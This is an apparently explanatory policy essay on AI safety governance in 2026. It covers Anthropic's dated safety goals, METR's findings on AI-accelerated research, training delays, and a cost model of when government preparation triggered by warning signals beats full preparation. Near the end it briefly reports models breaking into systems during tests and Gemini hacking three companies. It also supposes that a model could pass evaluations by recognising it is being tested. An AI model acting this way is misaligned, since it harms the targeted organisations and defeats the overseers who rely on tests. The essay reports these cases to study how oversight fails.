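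The new policy relies on goals with dates. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around the safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outside testers Anthropic pays. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026. Outsiders can hold a company to a date more easily than to a promise of adequate safety. However, this goal committed Anthropic to do some work, not to stop as the old pledge had, and Anthropic itself assessed whether it had succeeded.

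Another part of its policy concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In November, METR published a heavily redacted study of this acceleration at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the main finding that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI's own contribution to research. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

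Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, as she read the study and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold was meant to give warning, but if she is right, Anthropic crossed it before outsiders could measure it. Outsiders still cannot fully check her reading because Anthropic removed some of the findings that METR's conclusions about risk depended on.

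On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, moving the first stage from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry should slow down but that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei as saying the delay is meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no particular security incident had prompted the decision.

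Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. That is about an eighth of the time METR's measured task length takes to double, so the wait can give people a chance to notice a problem but will not slow progress much. A broader policy on the pace of development is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The delayed training is due to start that month, so if the policy is late, Anthropic may begin training its next model without it.

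Critics doubt that such voluntary steps would hold under pressure. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. Amodei's promise doesn't specify any observation that would have to change his belief, so nobody else can tell when the promise applies.

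The same essay argues that tests and audits need consequences, since the major companies already test their models before release. It also says that the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have let in lack the full employee-level access the companies had promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Landymore mocks OpenAI's Sam Altman for worrying about the speed of a technology he is building himself. The criticism is fair, but it leaves out what a company risks by slowing down alone.

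### How often the signal can fail

In the readiness example, the two-stage plan cost 10.6 on average, compared with 16 for preparing fully at once. That assumed that the government would get the answer in year two and act on it. Suppose instead that in a fast future it misses or ignores the signal with probability *q*. It then loses 100, where it would otherwise have spent 8 more and lost 30. The extra loss of 62 applies only in fast futures, which have a probability of 0.2, so the expected cost becomes

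10.6 + 0.2 × 62*q* = 10.6 + 12.4*q*

The two-stage plan is better than full preparation only when *q* is below about 0.44. When *q* is above about 0.76, the plan is worse than never preparing, because the government pays for a first stage that it rarely uses.

The limit is lower when fast AI is more likely.

| Probability of fast AI | Failure rate above which full preparation is cheaper |
|---|---|
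| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 60% | 6% |

A government that considers fast AI likely should therefore rely on a trigger only if it is very confident that the trigger will work.

Even a limit of 44 per cent is easier to reach than it seems, because evaluators must detect the signal and officials must act on it. If evaluators have a 25 per cent chance of missing the signal and officials have a 25 per cent chance of ignoring one they receive, the plan fails 43.75 per cent of the time, which is just enough to make full preparation cheaper. If officials react too late and still spend the 8, the limit falls to 39 per cent.

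The events of 2025 and 2026 are not enough to estimate *q*, which would require counting every occasion when a signal should have led to a response, including those nobody noticed. Companies disclosed many of the known cases themselves. Most of their responses delayed them by weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether a government would make a large payment or a company would accept a year's delay.

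But the cases do show what makes failure more likely. Warning signs can go unnoticed in a company's own records. KTVU reports that Anthropic found three break-ins by its models when it reviewed 141,000 test runs, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. A government that had to decide in the summer would not have had that information. Competition also makes a company more likely to ignore a signal it has seen, as Anthropic acknowledged when it changed its policy in February.

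Other practices reduce *q*. OpenAI began its August response to Astra when it could not rule out the danger, so the response did not depend on a conclusive test. Outside evaluators found weaknesses that OpenAI's own monitoring had left open. A first response that imposes little burden and is easy to reverse also helps, because officials then have less reason to argue about the evidence.

The most helpful change may be for the government to complete its preparation by default whenever no usable answer arrives. The two-stage plan would then need only a 16 per cent chance of a timely answer, as in the original example.

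This works when evidence is missing or disputed, but not when a test wrongly indicates that there is no danger. If a model passes because it recognises that it is being tested, the government will confidently cancel its preparations. The government therefore also needs evidence that the model cannot influence in the same way, such as records of what the model has done in ordinary use.
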